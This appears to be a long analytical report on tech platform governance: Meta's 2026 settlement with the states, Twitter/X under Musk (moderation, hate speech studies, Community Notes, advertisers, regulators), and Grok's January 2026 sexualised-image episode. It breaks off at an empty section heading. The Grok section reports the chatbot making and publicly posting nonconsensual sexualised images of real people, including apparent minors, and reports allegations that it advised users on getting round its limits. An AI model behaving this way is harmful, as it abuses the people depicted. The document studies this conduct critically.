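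*Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) compares the deal with Meta's $1.4 billion privacy settlement with Texas in 2024, the previous record for a large technology company in the past four years. The new settlement equals about 28% of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60.5 billion on revenue of $201 billion.

| Case | Sum | Share of Meta's 2025 profit | Time Meta took to earn it |
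| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles verdict, with Google | $6 million | 0.01% | Under an hour |
| New Mexico, both awards | $942 million | 1.6% | 6 days |
| States' settlement, certain part | $12.2 billion | 20% | 74 days |
| States' settlement, maximum | $17.2 billion | 28% | 104 days |

Meta will spread the settlement over ten years, so the guaranteed part will cost it about $1.2 billion a year. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from advertising to Americans aged 13 to 17. This is a rough estimate, modelled from public data, of revenue rather than profit, but it suggests that teenage users would still have been worth keeping at that annual cost. Shareholders will still notice the settlement, because Meta expects to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for it in the third quarter of 2026, after a $2.4 billion legal charge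 in the second, according to PPC Land.

The payments stay the same whether Instagram does more or less harm next year, so they give Meta little direct reason to be more careful, except as a warning of what future suits could cost. The required changes to the apps do more to prevent harm, because they set a minimum level of protection regardless of how much Meta would prefer to spend. The threat of a much larger penalty probably helped the states win these changes. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta had said in a court filing that penalties in the case could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely or impossible.

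Critics want more from the settlement. EPIC, a privacy organisation, calls Meta's commitments an improvement but points out that about 30% of the money is not guaranteed. Calvert (2026) observes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that a settlement is a compromise and rarely satisfies advocacy groups. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims. In April 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off its platforms. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue.

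### Shareholders against Zuckerberg's votes

Shareholders have tried for years to reduce Zuckerberg's power, but his votes have defeated every attempt. In 2019, according to estimates at the time, about 83% of outside investors' votes supported giving every share one vote, and 68% supported replacing him with an independent chair, but both proposals failed. Even a proposal supported by every ordinary shareholder would still get only about 39% of the vote today.

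Shareholders have had somewhat better results in court. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his wealth without losing control. Investors sued in Delaware, and he dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. In July 2025, on the second day of trial, he and other current and former directors settled a shareholder suit over failures to protect users' privacy. The company received $190 million of the $8 billion that the shareholders had sought.

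James McRitchie, a shareholder activist who owned shares in many companies, argued more broadly that Meta's directors had breached their duties by pursuing its profit at the expense of the wider economy, and therefore of his other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024, ruling that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company and need not protect what those investors own elsewhere.

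## Twitter under Elon Musk: content moderation after a change of owner

Before October 2022, Twitter had no controlling owner. Each share carried one vote, investment funds held most of the shares, and co-founder Jack Dorsey owned only about 2%. On 27 October 2022, Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion, took it off the stock market and dismissed its top executives. He later renamed it X. The sale is close to a natural experiment, in which one thing changes without researchers arranging it and they can study the effects. When the sale closed, control passed from dispersed shareholders to Musk, while the platform, its users and the laws it operated under stayed the same.

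Musk had said openly that he wanted fewer restrictions on speech, but Twitter's shareholders did not try to protect its moderation from him. He offered them $54.20 a share, 38% above the price before he revealed his first stake. When he tried to back out in July, Twitter's directors sued him in Delaware to make him complete the purchase. Directors who sell a Delaware company for cash must generally seek the best price for its shareholders, so Twitter's directors had little room to consider how the sale would affect users.

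Twitter also had failings before Musk bought it. In May 2022 it paid $150 million to settle US government charges that it had used phone numbers collected for account security to target advertisements. In October 2022 The Washington Post reported that Twitter's managers had been planning to cut nearly a quarter of the workforce even without the sale. It is therefore fair to compare Twitter under Musk with a company that would have shrunk anyway.

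### What Musk changed

| Date | Change | Effect on finances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | Dismissed about half of 7,500 staff, with more cuts later | Large saving |
| November 2022 | Sold the verification checkmark, once reserved for notable accounts, for $8 a month | New revenue |
| November 2022 | Restored Donald Trump's account, then most other suspended accounts | Little direct effect |
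| November 2022 | Stopped enforcing the rule against COVID-19 misinformation | Small saving |
| December 2022 | Disbanded a council of outside safety advisers | Almost none |
| From February 2023 | Ended free access to data, including for researchers | Some new revenue |
| April 2023 | Removed a specific protection for transgender people from the rules on hateful conduct | Almost none |

Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that about 1,500 employees remained. Trust and safety shrank less than the rest of the company. According to figures X gave Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, its trust and safety staff fell by 30% worldwide between the sale and the end of May 2023. The number of contract moderators, who judge individual posts, fell from 2,613 to 2,305, while the number of trust and safety engineers, who build the tools for finding those posts, fell from 279 to 55.

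Debt partly explains the cuts. Banks lent about $13 billion for the purchase, which Twitter itself had to repay. Twitter had lost $221 million in 2021, and the loans raised its annual interest costs from about $50 million to more than $1 billion. When Musk announced the layoffs, he said Twitter was losing over $4 million a day. Any owner with that debt would have had to cut deeply, although Musk had agreed to the financing himself.

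Restoring accounts and changing the rules saved almost no money and risked driving advertisers away, so debt does not explain those decisions. Musk made several of them personally. The day after the purchase, he promised to make no major decisions on content or suspended accounts until a new council with diverse viewpoints had met. Three weeks later, with no council in place, he asked Twitter's users to vote on whether to restore Trump's account. About 52% of 15 million votes were in favour, and he restored it. A second poll led to the wider amnesty for suspended accounts.

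The new paid checkmark was meant to reduce Twitter's dependence on advertisers. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in November 2022 that the trust and safety team had warned before the launch, in a seven-page document, that scammers would pay to impersonate people and companies. Impersonators appeared as soon as it launched. A fake account for the drug company Eli Lilly announced free insulin, and Twitter suspended sales within days. It resumed them a month later with more vetting. In this case the impersonation quickly harmed the company too, by angering advertisers, and Musk reacted quickly.

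### Did hate speech increase?

The most detailed evidence comes from *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. The researchers collected posts containing slurs from a fixed list, in five random five-minute windows each day. They kept only the non-sexual posts that Google's Perspective tool rated as toxic. They read 100 of these and judged 91 to be clearly harmful. Most of the others objected to a slur or used one that its targets had reclaimed. For comparison, the researchers also sampled posts containing the ordinary words "thing", "any" or "tell".

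| Estimated weekly average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| Posts with homophobic slurs | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with racist slurs | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with transphobic slurs | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

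Hateful posts became about 38% more common after adjusting for the growth in ordinary posts. The increase in likes on hateful posts contradicts Musk's statement in December 2022 that people were seeing less hate speech, though likes are an imperfect substitute for views, which Twitter did not publish before the sale. Hateful posts received only slightly more likes each than before (2.7 rather than 2.4), so most of the increase in likes came from the larger number of hateful posts. The paper puts the growth in likes on ordinary posts at 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly averages imply 32%. All three figures are well below the 70% growth in likes on hateful posts.

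The sampling windows covered less than 2% of each day, so the weekly estimates rest on roughly 38 hateful posts before the sale and 56 after. For transphobic slurs, the numbers were about two and seven. That increase was probably real, but its exact size is unreliable. The method also misses coded hate speech and the 69% of posts not in English.

Other studies found similar increases. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) found that people who had posted hateful messages did so more often in the month after the sale than in the month before. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, estimated in 2023 that antisemitic posts in English had roughly doubled after the sale.

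It is harder to say how much of the increase Musk caused, because there is no second Twitter that kept its old owner to compare with. American midterm elections took place 12 days after the sale, some users left for other platforms, and a boycott of Bud Light beer over an advertisement with a transgender woman produced the largest spike, in April 2023. The increase also began shortly before Musk took over, so his policies cannot have started it. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser rules, since Musk had promised them, in which case the coming change of owner contributed to the increase before he changed any policy.

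X says that it now limits the reach of hateful posts instead of always removing them, a policy it announced in April 2023 and calls "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". The study's data end less than two months later, so the study is a poor test of the policy. X still enforces its rules in general. It reported suspending 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024, up from 1.6 million in the first half of 2022. But only 2,361 of those suspensions were for hateful conduct, compared with more than 100,000 in the second half of 2021. The definitions changed in between, but a fall this large fits a deliberate change of policy.

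Musk had also promised to defeat spam bots. Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same strings of hashtags, shared the same posts or were active at the same times, and found no significant fall in their activity. A random sample of 100 accounts from after the sale looked more like bots than 100 from before it, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers gave more weight to accounts that posted often. Musk does not appear to have reduced the problem by mid-2023, even though he wanted to and bots harm the business.

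This work would be hard to repeat for later years. X cut off the researchers' access while they were still collecting data, so their sample of ordinary posts is smaller after November 2022.

### Does X favour its owner's posts and politics?

One private benefit of controlling a social network is a larger audience. In February 2023, Platformer reported that Musk had summoned engineers after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl received about 29 million views and Musk's own received about 9 million. According to its sources, the engineers then multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk called the report false and said that his likes and views, relative to his number of followers, showed no such boost.

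Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) looked for a later change in engagement and found that from about 13 July 2024, views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, more than for other prominent accounts. But that was the day of an assassination attempt on Trump, whom Musk endorsed within the hour. The rise could have come from greater public interest in Musk or from a change in how X ranks posts, and outsiders cannot separate the two without X's internal data.

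The evidence on politics is better, because researchers have run experiments. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks. The algorithm showed people more conservative material, and those who switched to it became more conservative on some issues. Those who switched away from it did not move back, perhaps because they still followed accounts they had found through it.

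A general lean to the right does not prove that Musk tilted the algorithm, because Twitter's own researchers had found a similar lean before he arrived. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues (2022) used a long-running experiment on nearly two million accounts and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. A system that promotes whatever people respond to can favour one side without anyone intending it. The reported boost to Musk's own posts is a more direct sign of interference, but the report rests on anonymous sources.

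### Free speech and Community Notes

Musk's argument for buying Twitter was that a small group of employees had too much power over public debate, and some of the company's earlier decisions supported it. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, a decision that Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, soon called wrong. Internal documents that Musk gave to journalists showed that staff had quietly limited the reach of some accounts, including that of Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed COVID-19 lockdowns.

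Community Notes is the best evidence that there is another way to do it. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, so Musk did not invent it, but he extended it worldwide and made it the main answer to misinformation. A simple majority cannot get a note published. The system predicts each rating with the formula

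rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u measures how generous a rater is, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that the system learns from past ratings. This scale often resembles the political left-right spectrum. The remaining term, i_n, measures the note's appeal to people on both sides. X generally shows a note if i_n is above about 0.4.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5 across all notes. If 90 raters on the left rate a note 1 and 10 on the right rate it 0, the note averages 0.9, but the formula attributes the gap between the groups entirely to politics, so i_n is 0 and the note stays hidden. If both groups rate a note 0.95, i_n is 0.45 and the note appears.

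Notes seem to slow the spread of false posts. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites an experiment on the platform before the sale in which showing a note cut reposts by up to 34%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated that a note reduced the further spread of right-leaning posts by 55% and of left-leaning posts by 42%. Notes worked better when they appeared early, which is a serious limitation because raters from both sides need time to agree and many posts spread mostly within hours.

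Findings on the effects of Community Notes vary, however. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same researchers. One found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, while the other found that they had no effect on engagement. The paper also reports that readers of all political views trusted notes more than bare warning labels. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), users are more likely to delete a post after it receives a note, but the note can also bring them more followers and angrier replies.

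The system also seems fairly independent of its owner's politics. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) found that published notes corrected Republicans more often than Democrats. Notes have corrected Musk himself. In February 2025 he complained that governments and the traditional media were gaming the system, and said he would fix it.

Community Notes can correct a false claim, but they offer little protection to someone facing abuse or threats. So they support Musk's argument about misinformation much more than they support his decision to relax the rules on hate.

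Musk has also defended speech inconsistently. In December 2022 Twitter suspended several journalists who had written about an account that tracked his private jet, then restored most of them after another poll. The news site Rest of World found that in his first six months Twitter fully complied with 83% of government demands for censorship or user data (808 of 971), up from about half in the year before. Musk says that free speech means what the law allows. This position is coherent, but it gives little protection to people in countries with repressive laws.

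X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Michigan Public, 2024).

### The advertisers leave

About 90% of Twitter's revenue came from advertisers. General Motors, Volkswagen and others paused their spending within days of Musk's purchase. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November he endorsed a post accusing Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people, and the campaign group Media Matters published examples of advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. IBM, Apple, Disney and other companies then stopped advertising.

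On stage at a New York conference, Musk apologised for his post but swore at the departing advertisers and said he did not want them. He accused them of trying to blackmail him with money and said the boycott would kill the company.

Advertising brought in about $4 billion of Twitter's $4.4 billion revenue in 2022, according to Social Media Today. By 2025, advertising sales at X, as Twitter is now called, had fallen 55% to $1.8 billion. Subscriptions made up only part of the loss. X had about 4.4 million paying subscribers in early 2026, who would bring in roughly $420 million a year at $8 a month each.

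Musk owned roughly three-quarters of X, so he bore most of the loss, which few people could have afforded. X may also have given him benefits that don't appear in its financial accounts, such as political influence and posts for training his AI models. When xAI took over X in March 2025, the share deal valued X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what X was worth.

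Advertisers won some changes. In 2023 X hired Linda Yaccarino, a senior advertising executive, as chief executive. It also gave companies more control over which posts appeared beside their advertisements, but it did not restore its earlier moderation rules. Control over placement helps companies keep their advertisements away from abusive posts without helping the people those posts target.

In August 2024 X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies, alleging an illegal boycott organised through the federation's Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a group that set common standards for where advertisements should appear. The federation closed the group two days later, citing the strain on its resources. In March 2026, 19 months after the group closed, a federal judge in Dallas dismissed the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming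 Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), she ruled that X had not shown harm from an antitrust violation, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices.

The US government also made coordinated boycotts riskier. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that they did not agree with others to withhold advertising over a publisher's political views. Individual advertisers could still choose where to advertise. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, reports that X's advertising revenue rose by $116 million in 2025, or about 7%. Some advertisers may have returned because the audience was worth paying for, and others because they feared a lawsuit or wanted to please Musk, who was close to the president. The revenue figures don't show how much each motive mattered.

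X's advertising revenue fell by $100 million in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, which SpaceX attributes to a rebuild of its advertising system. X's advertising revenue in 2025 was equal to only about a tenth of SpaceX's total revenue, so another boycott would now hurt Musk less than the first one did.

### Regulators in Europe and a court in Brazil

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and two years later fined it €120 million (about $140 million at the time), the first fine under the act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists among the reasons a paid checkmark that deceives users and a database of advertisements that is too hard to search. The Commission also found that X had denied researchers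 access to public data, but none of these breaches concerns how much hate speech X allows.

The fine equals about four weeks of X's advertising sales. The Commission addressed it to Musk personally as well as to his companies. This is unusual and could matter more than the amount, because he cannot leave other shareholders to pay the whole fine. Musk, X and xAI's holding company filed separate appeals in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. ADF International (2026), a legal advocacy group that supports X, calls the Digital Services Act a censorship law and reports X's argument that the Commission violated the company's right to due process.

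X has nevertheless agreed to some changes. In *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission describes a plan under which X will improve its advertising database, give eligible researchers free access to public data and drop the contract terms that forbid them to collect it themselves. A board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak audit measures, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. If X complies, researchers will regain some of the access they had before the sale.

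The appeal has become a diplomatic dispute. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in court. The department accused the Commission of overreaching to control American companies, and the Commission replied that it would defend the fine. Such political support lowers the share of harm that an owner can expect to pay for, and Musk is better placed than most owners to get it.

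The Commission is still investigating X. In January 2026 it extended the 2023 investigation to cover the risks of X's recommendation system, including a switch to ranking by Grok, xAI's chatbot. It also opened a separate investigation of sexualised images made with Grok. In September, the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced that it was examining whether X's age checks work (*Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, 2026).

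Brazil got X to comply much faster. In August 2024 its Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X, which had refused to suspend accounts accused of spreading disinformation and had closed its Brazilian office. Musk called the judge who issued the order a dictator, but X then suspended the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid about $5 million in fines, and the court lifted the block after 39 days. Losing one of its largest markets evidently worried X far more than the fines did. But the block also cut off some 20 million Brazilians who had done nothing wrong, and a government that wanted to suppress its critics could use the same power.

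## Grok: sexualised images of real people on X

Grok is a chatbot that Musk's AI company, xAI, launched in 2023 and built into X. In late December 2025, X gave all its users a tool for altering pictures on the platform by telling Grok what to change. Within days, people were using it to sexualise ordinary photos of women, and some of children. When Twitter relaxed its rules on hate speech, the abuse still came from users, but this time the company's own software made the pictures and Grok's account published them. xAI owned X by then and Musk controlled xAI, so he had the final say over the tool, the platform and the rules for both.

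### From the launch to the restrictions

Users could ask Grok to alter a photo without permission from the person in it or whoever had posted it. They could make the request in a public reply, and Grok's account would post the altered picture below the original, where the person's friends and colleagues might see it. Software for faking nude pictures had existed for years, but people had to find it, often pay for it, and distribute the results themselves. On X they could make and share the pictures in one place for free.

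Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. He posted laughing emojis about pictures altered to show famous people in bikinis and shared one of himself. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that he also praised X's user growth during those days. Baltimore, which sued xAI in March 2026, says his bikini picture publicly boosted the trend, according to Particle.news' *Baltimore Sues Musk’s xAI Over Grok Deepfakes, Seeking Court-Ordered Fixes and Fines*. On 3 January he warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users and left the tool unchanged.

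| Date in January 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | India gives X 72 hours to report what it is doing about the images |
| 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opens an investigation of X |
| 14 | California opens an investigation, and X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |
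| 23 | Attorneys general of 35 American states and territories write to xAI |
| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

The restriction to subscribers did little to protect the people in the pictures, because subscribers could still generate such images, as could anyone who used Grok's separate app or website. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims because it made the creation of unlawful images a premium service. Virginia later alleged in court that the change "simply made that generation profitable", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

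The 14 January change was the first to limit what Grok would do rather than who could ask, and it applied to subscribers too. X also promised to block such edits in the app wherever they are illegal. On the same day, Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting was meant to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones, as in R-rated films. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he calls this "the de facto standard in America".

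### How many images?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that X had unsuccessfully sued. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI classifier picked out the sexualised images, and staff checked by hand the ones that seemed to show children. About 13,000 images in the sample were sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on the platform, which gives roughly 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them appearing to show children. (The state lawsuits put the period at eight days, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).)

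The first figure has a small sampling error, about 30,000 either way. The second is based on only 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds more error.

CCDH's estimate of three million depends more on its definition of a sexualised image than on its sampling. It counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, a swimsuit or similarly revealing clothes, as well as more explicit pictures. It didn't have the users' requests or the original photos, so it could not tell how many of the people were real, had consented, or were already wearing a swimsuit. The estimate therefore covers all sexualised images, and the number of nonconsensual ones must be lower. The New York Times used a narrower measure and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.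 In the previous nine days, Grok had posted only about 300,000 images in total.

Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. CCDH's figure doesn't directly contradict him, since a sexualised image need not be naked. But a week earlier the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, had said its analysts found criminal images of girls on a dark web forum whose users said they had made them with Grok.

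### What Grok would still do

Reuters tested the new limits twice in January. In the middle of the month, nine of its reporters gave Grok's chatbot clothed photos of themselves and colleagues, and in many cases told it that the people had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%). In a second round at the end of the month, it did so in 29 of 43 (67%). The fall may reflect a change in the software or just different requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such images in large numbers. X had therefore restricted the public account much more thoroughly than the private chatbot.

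In March 2026, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it disobeyed. Offlimits, the Dutch organisation that brought the case, had shown shortly before the hearing that the tool could still make such images. In June, WIRED found explicit fakes of famous women on Grok's website, and xAI removed the ones it was shown, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This shows that xAI had failed to remove the images, but doesn't establish when they were made.

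The evidence for late 2026 is less clear. Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok can still make nonconsensual sexual images and advises users on getting around its limits. But Popular AI reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested it shortly before suing. The safeguards have probably improved since January without becoming reliable.

### Were weak safeguards a choice?

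Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. None of them produced an image, and they typically responded with a warning about consent. If every image tool had failed as Grok did, the episode would be little evidence about xAI's owner. The test was small, and Reuters did not try to get around the refusals, but Grok usually complied under the same conditions.

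In December 2025, shortly before the Grok episode, WIRED reported that users had got Grok's rivals Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures, and confirmed it in limited tests of its own. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that many image generators had filters against explicit material and that researchers in one study had got past them with enough effort. Grok seemed to have some filters too. Virginia's claim that xAI removed industry-standard protections is therefore fair for ordinary use, but no company had a filter that stopped every determined user. Unlike Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini did not publish the results automatically under the victim's own post.

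xAI's written instructions to Grok are stronger evidence. The company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that an AI model receives before a user's request. According to Virginia's complaint, as OPB reports it, they told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. Taken literally, the second instruction is true, since a 19-year-old is a teenager. But a company worried about images of children would want its model to be cautious when age is unclear, and this instruction pushed it the other way.

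xAI also had a relevant barrier before December. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) recalls that the image tool was at first part of a separate app, which put some obstacles in the way of using photos of real people. The version on X invited users to alter whatever photo they were looking at. And once X decided to stop its public account from undressing people, it largely did so within days, so the January flood was not a technical problem that nobody knew how to reduce.

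xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The evidence fits a company that wanted a more permissive product and put too little work into enforcing those rules in its software. It does not prove that Musk wanted sexualised images of real women or children. Virginia goes further and alleges that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature".

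### Warnings and the safety team

Outsiders had warned of this outcome for months. The Consumer Federation and 14 other groups asked regulators to investigate the image tool in August 2025, shortly after a reporter at The Verge found that it made topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. More than thirty organisations separately urged the White House to reconsider the government's use of Grok, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The blog also quotes experts who called xAI's approach to safety "reckless". The best-known critics of that approach worked for rival labs, which had an obvious interest in criticising a competitor, but anyone could easily check their complaint that xAI had released a powerful model without publishing safety tests.

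Internal warnings are harder to assess. In September 2025, Business Insider spoke to more than 30 current and former xAI workers, 12 of whom said they had come across sexually explicit material, including user requests for abusive images of children. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned xAI that its tools could make illegal sexual images. New Mexico goes further, alleging that employees, testers and users warned both xAI and Musk, and that management dismissed or ignored them (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). The dates matter because a warning from August would show that xAI launched the editor knowing the risk, while one from January would show only that it was slow to react. *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the state's announcement of the suit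 does not date the warnings.

Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok, is suing the company for retaliation under California's whistleblower law. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly told supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders. The warnings described in eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* were about discrimination and information on weapons of mass destruction. If Kim proves his case, it would be evidence of how xAI treated safety concerns in general, but not of whether it foresaw the sexual images.

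xAI had very few people to act on any warning. Its AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, the Post reported, when comparable teams at rivals had dozens. CNN reported in January 2026 that three leading staff had left in the weeks before the scandal, among them the head of product safety and the head of safety in post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour. According to CNN's sources, Musk had long objected to what he saw as excessive censorship of Grok and had recently told a meeting that he was unhappy with restrictions on the image tool. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but the three departures are a matter of record, because the people concerned announced them on X.

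xAI could have afforded a larger safety team. It was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month in 2025, and ten more safety engineers at $1 million a year each would have cost as much as roughly seven hours of that spending. When critics raised the subject in February 2026, Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI and that a separate department with no power would only reassure outsiders. He has a point about departments without power, but somebody still has to test a new tool for abuse before release and be able to delay it. xAI has not identified anyone who did so in December.

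xAI did have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The August 2025 version dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and it set numerical limits for some of these risks. It set none for fake sexual images of real people. Such a framework can be useful against catastrophes and still do nothing about a common form of abuse.

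### Sex as a selling point

xAI marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other AI systems reject. In 2025 it added animated companions that flirt with users and a "spicy" setting for sexual images and video. Virginia alleges that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from its competitors and make money, The Record reports. There is a plausible commercial reason for doing so. Grok was well behind ChatGPT in users, and a company with a small share of the market has less to lose from offending people and more to gain from offering what the leader refuses to sell.

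A company can lawfully offer explicit pictures of imaginary adults without allowing such pictures of real people, but permitting any nudity makes the safeguards harder to build. A tool that refuses all nudity needs one filter, while one that permits it must also work out, for every request, whether the person is real and whether she is an adult. xAI had therefore chosen a product that needed more safety work than its rivals' products, and it had fewer people to do it. Minors were also among its users. Lawfare reports that a 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found "minimal content restrictions" and sexually explicit conversations with teenagers.

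Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same part of December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited by the Post. The Post also reported that Musk had promoted a new internal measure, the number of seconds that users were active. In early January, X's head of product said the platform had just had its days of highest engagement ever. This is weaker evidence that the image tool increased use, because American forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January and people use X to follow the news. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase came from the image tool, or how long the new users stayed.

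### Pressure from governments and Apple

X responded quickly to Indonesia and Malaysia, the first countries to block Grok. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X introduced further safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X gave written assurances. X also removed about 3,500 posts and 600 accounts in response to India's order, according to Indian press reports. The number of posts removed is tiny compared with CCDH's figure of 3 million, and removing posts does not stop Grok from making new images.

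Britain used several powers at once. Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block it. The data protection regulator opened its own inquiry, and in February the government brought into force a law, already passed by Parliament, that makes it a crime to create intimate images of an adult without consent. The European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's image tools before adding them to the platform, as the Digital Services Act requires. MindStudio, a software company, reports that Canada's privacy commissioner also opened a formal investigation. French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a criminal inquiry in which prosecutors have also summoned Musk.

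Apple may have mattered as much as any regulator. It told US senators in a letter, which NBC News reported on in April 2026, that it had found both X and Grok in breach of its App Store rules in January. It demanded changes, rejected one revised version of Grok as inadequate and threatened to remove the app. Removal would have cut xAI off from new iPhone users while downloads were rising. Apple can remove an app without a court order or a lengthy investigation, but it also answers to nobody for how it uses that power.

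X announced the limits of 14 January while these actions were under way, so no single body can be given the credit. It is much clearer that Musk at first preferred to warn users and leave the product alone. Before the change, X mostly faced threats to access, such as national blocks and removal from the App Store. These would have lost the company users within days, whereas fines arrive years later, if at all.

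American authorities first responded by sending xAI letters. On 16 January, California ordered the company to stop making and distributing the images, citing state laws on child abuse material, fake sexual images and unfair business practices. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the D.C. Attorney General's office, lists four demands from the joint letter that attorneys general sent next: that xAI explain how it would prevent such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible and let people decide whether Grok may edit what they post. The last demand would protect people even when the filters fail, but only if they have an account. Since May 2026, a federal law has also required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, though thousands of people may see them before then.

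### Three state lawsuits

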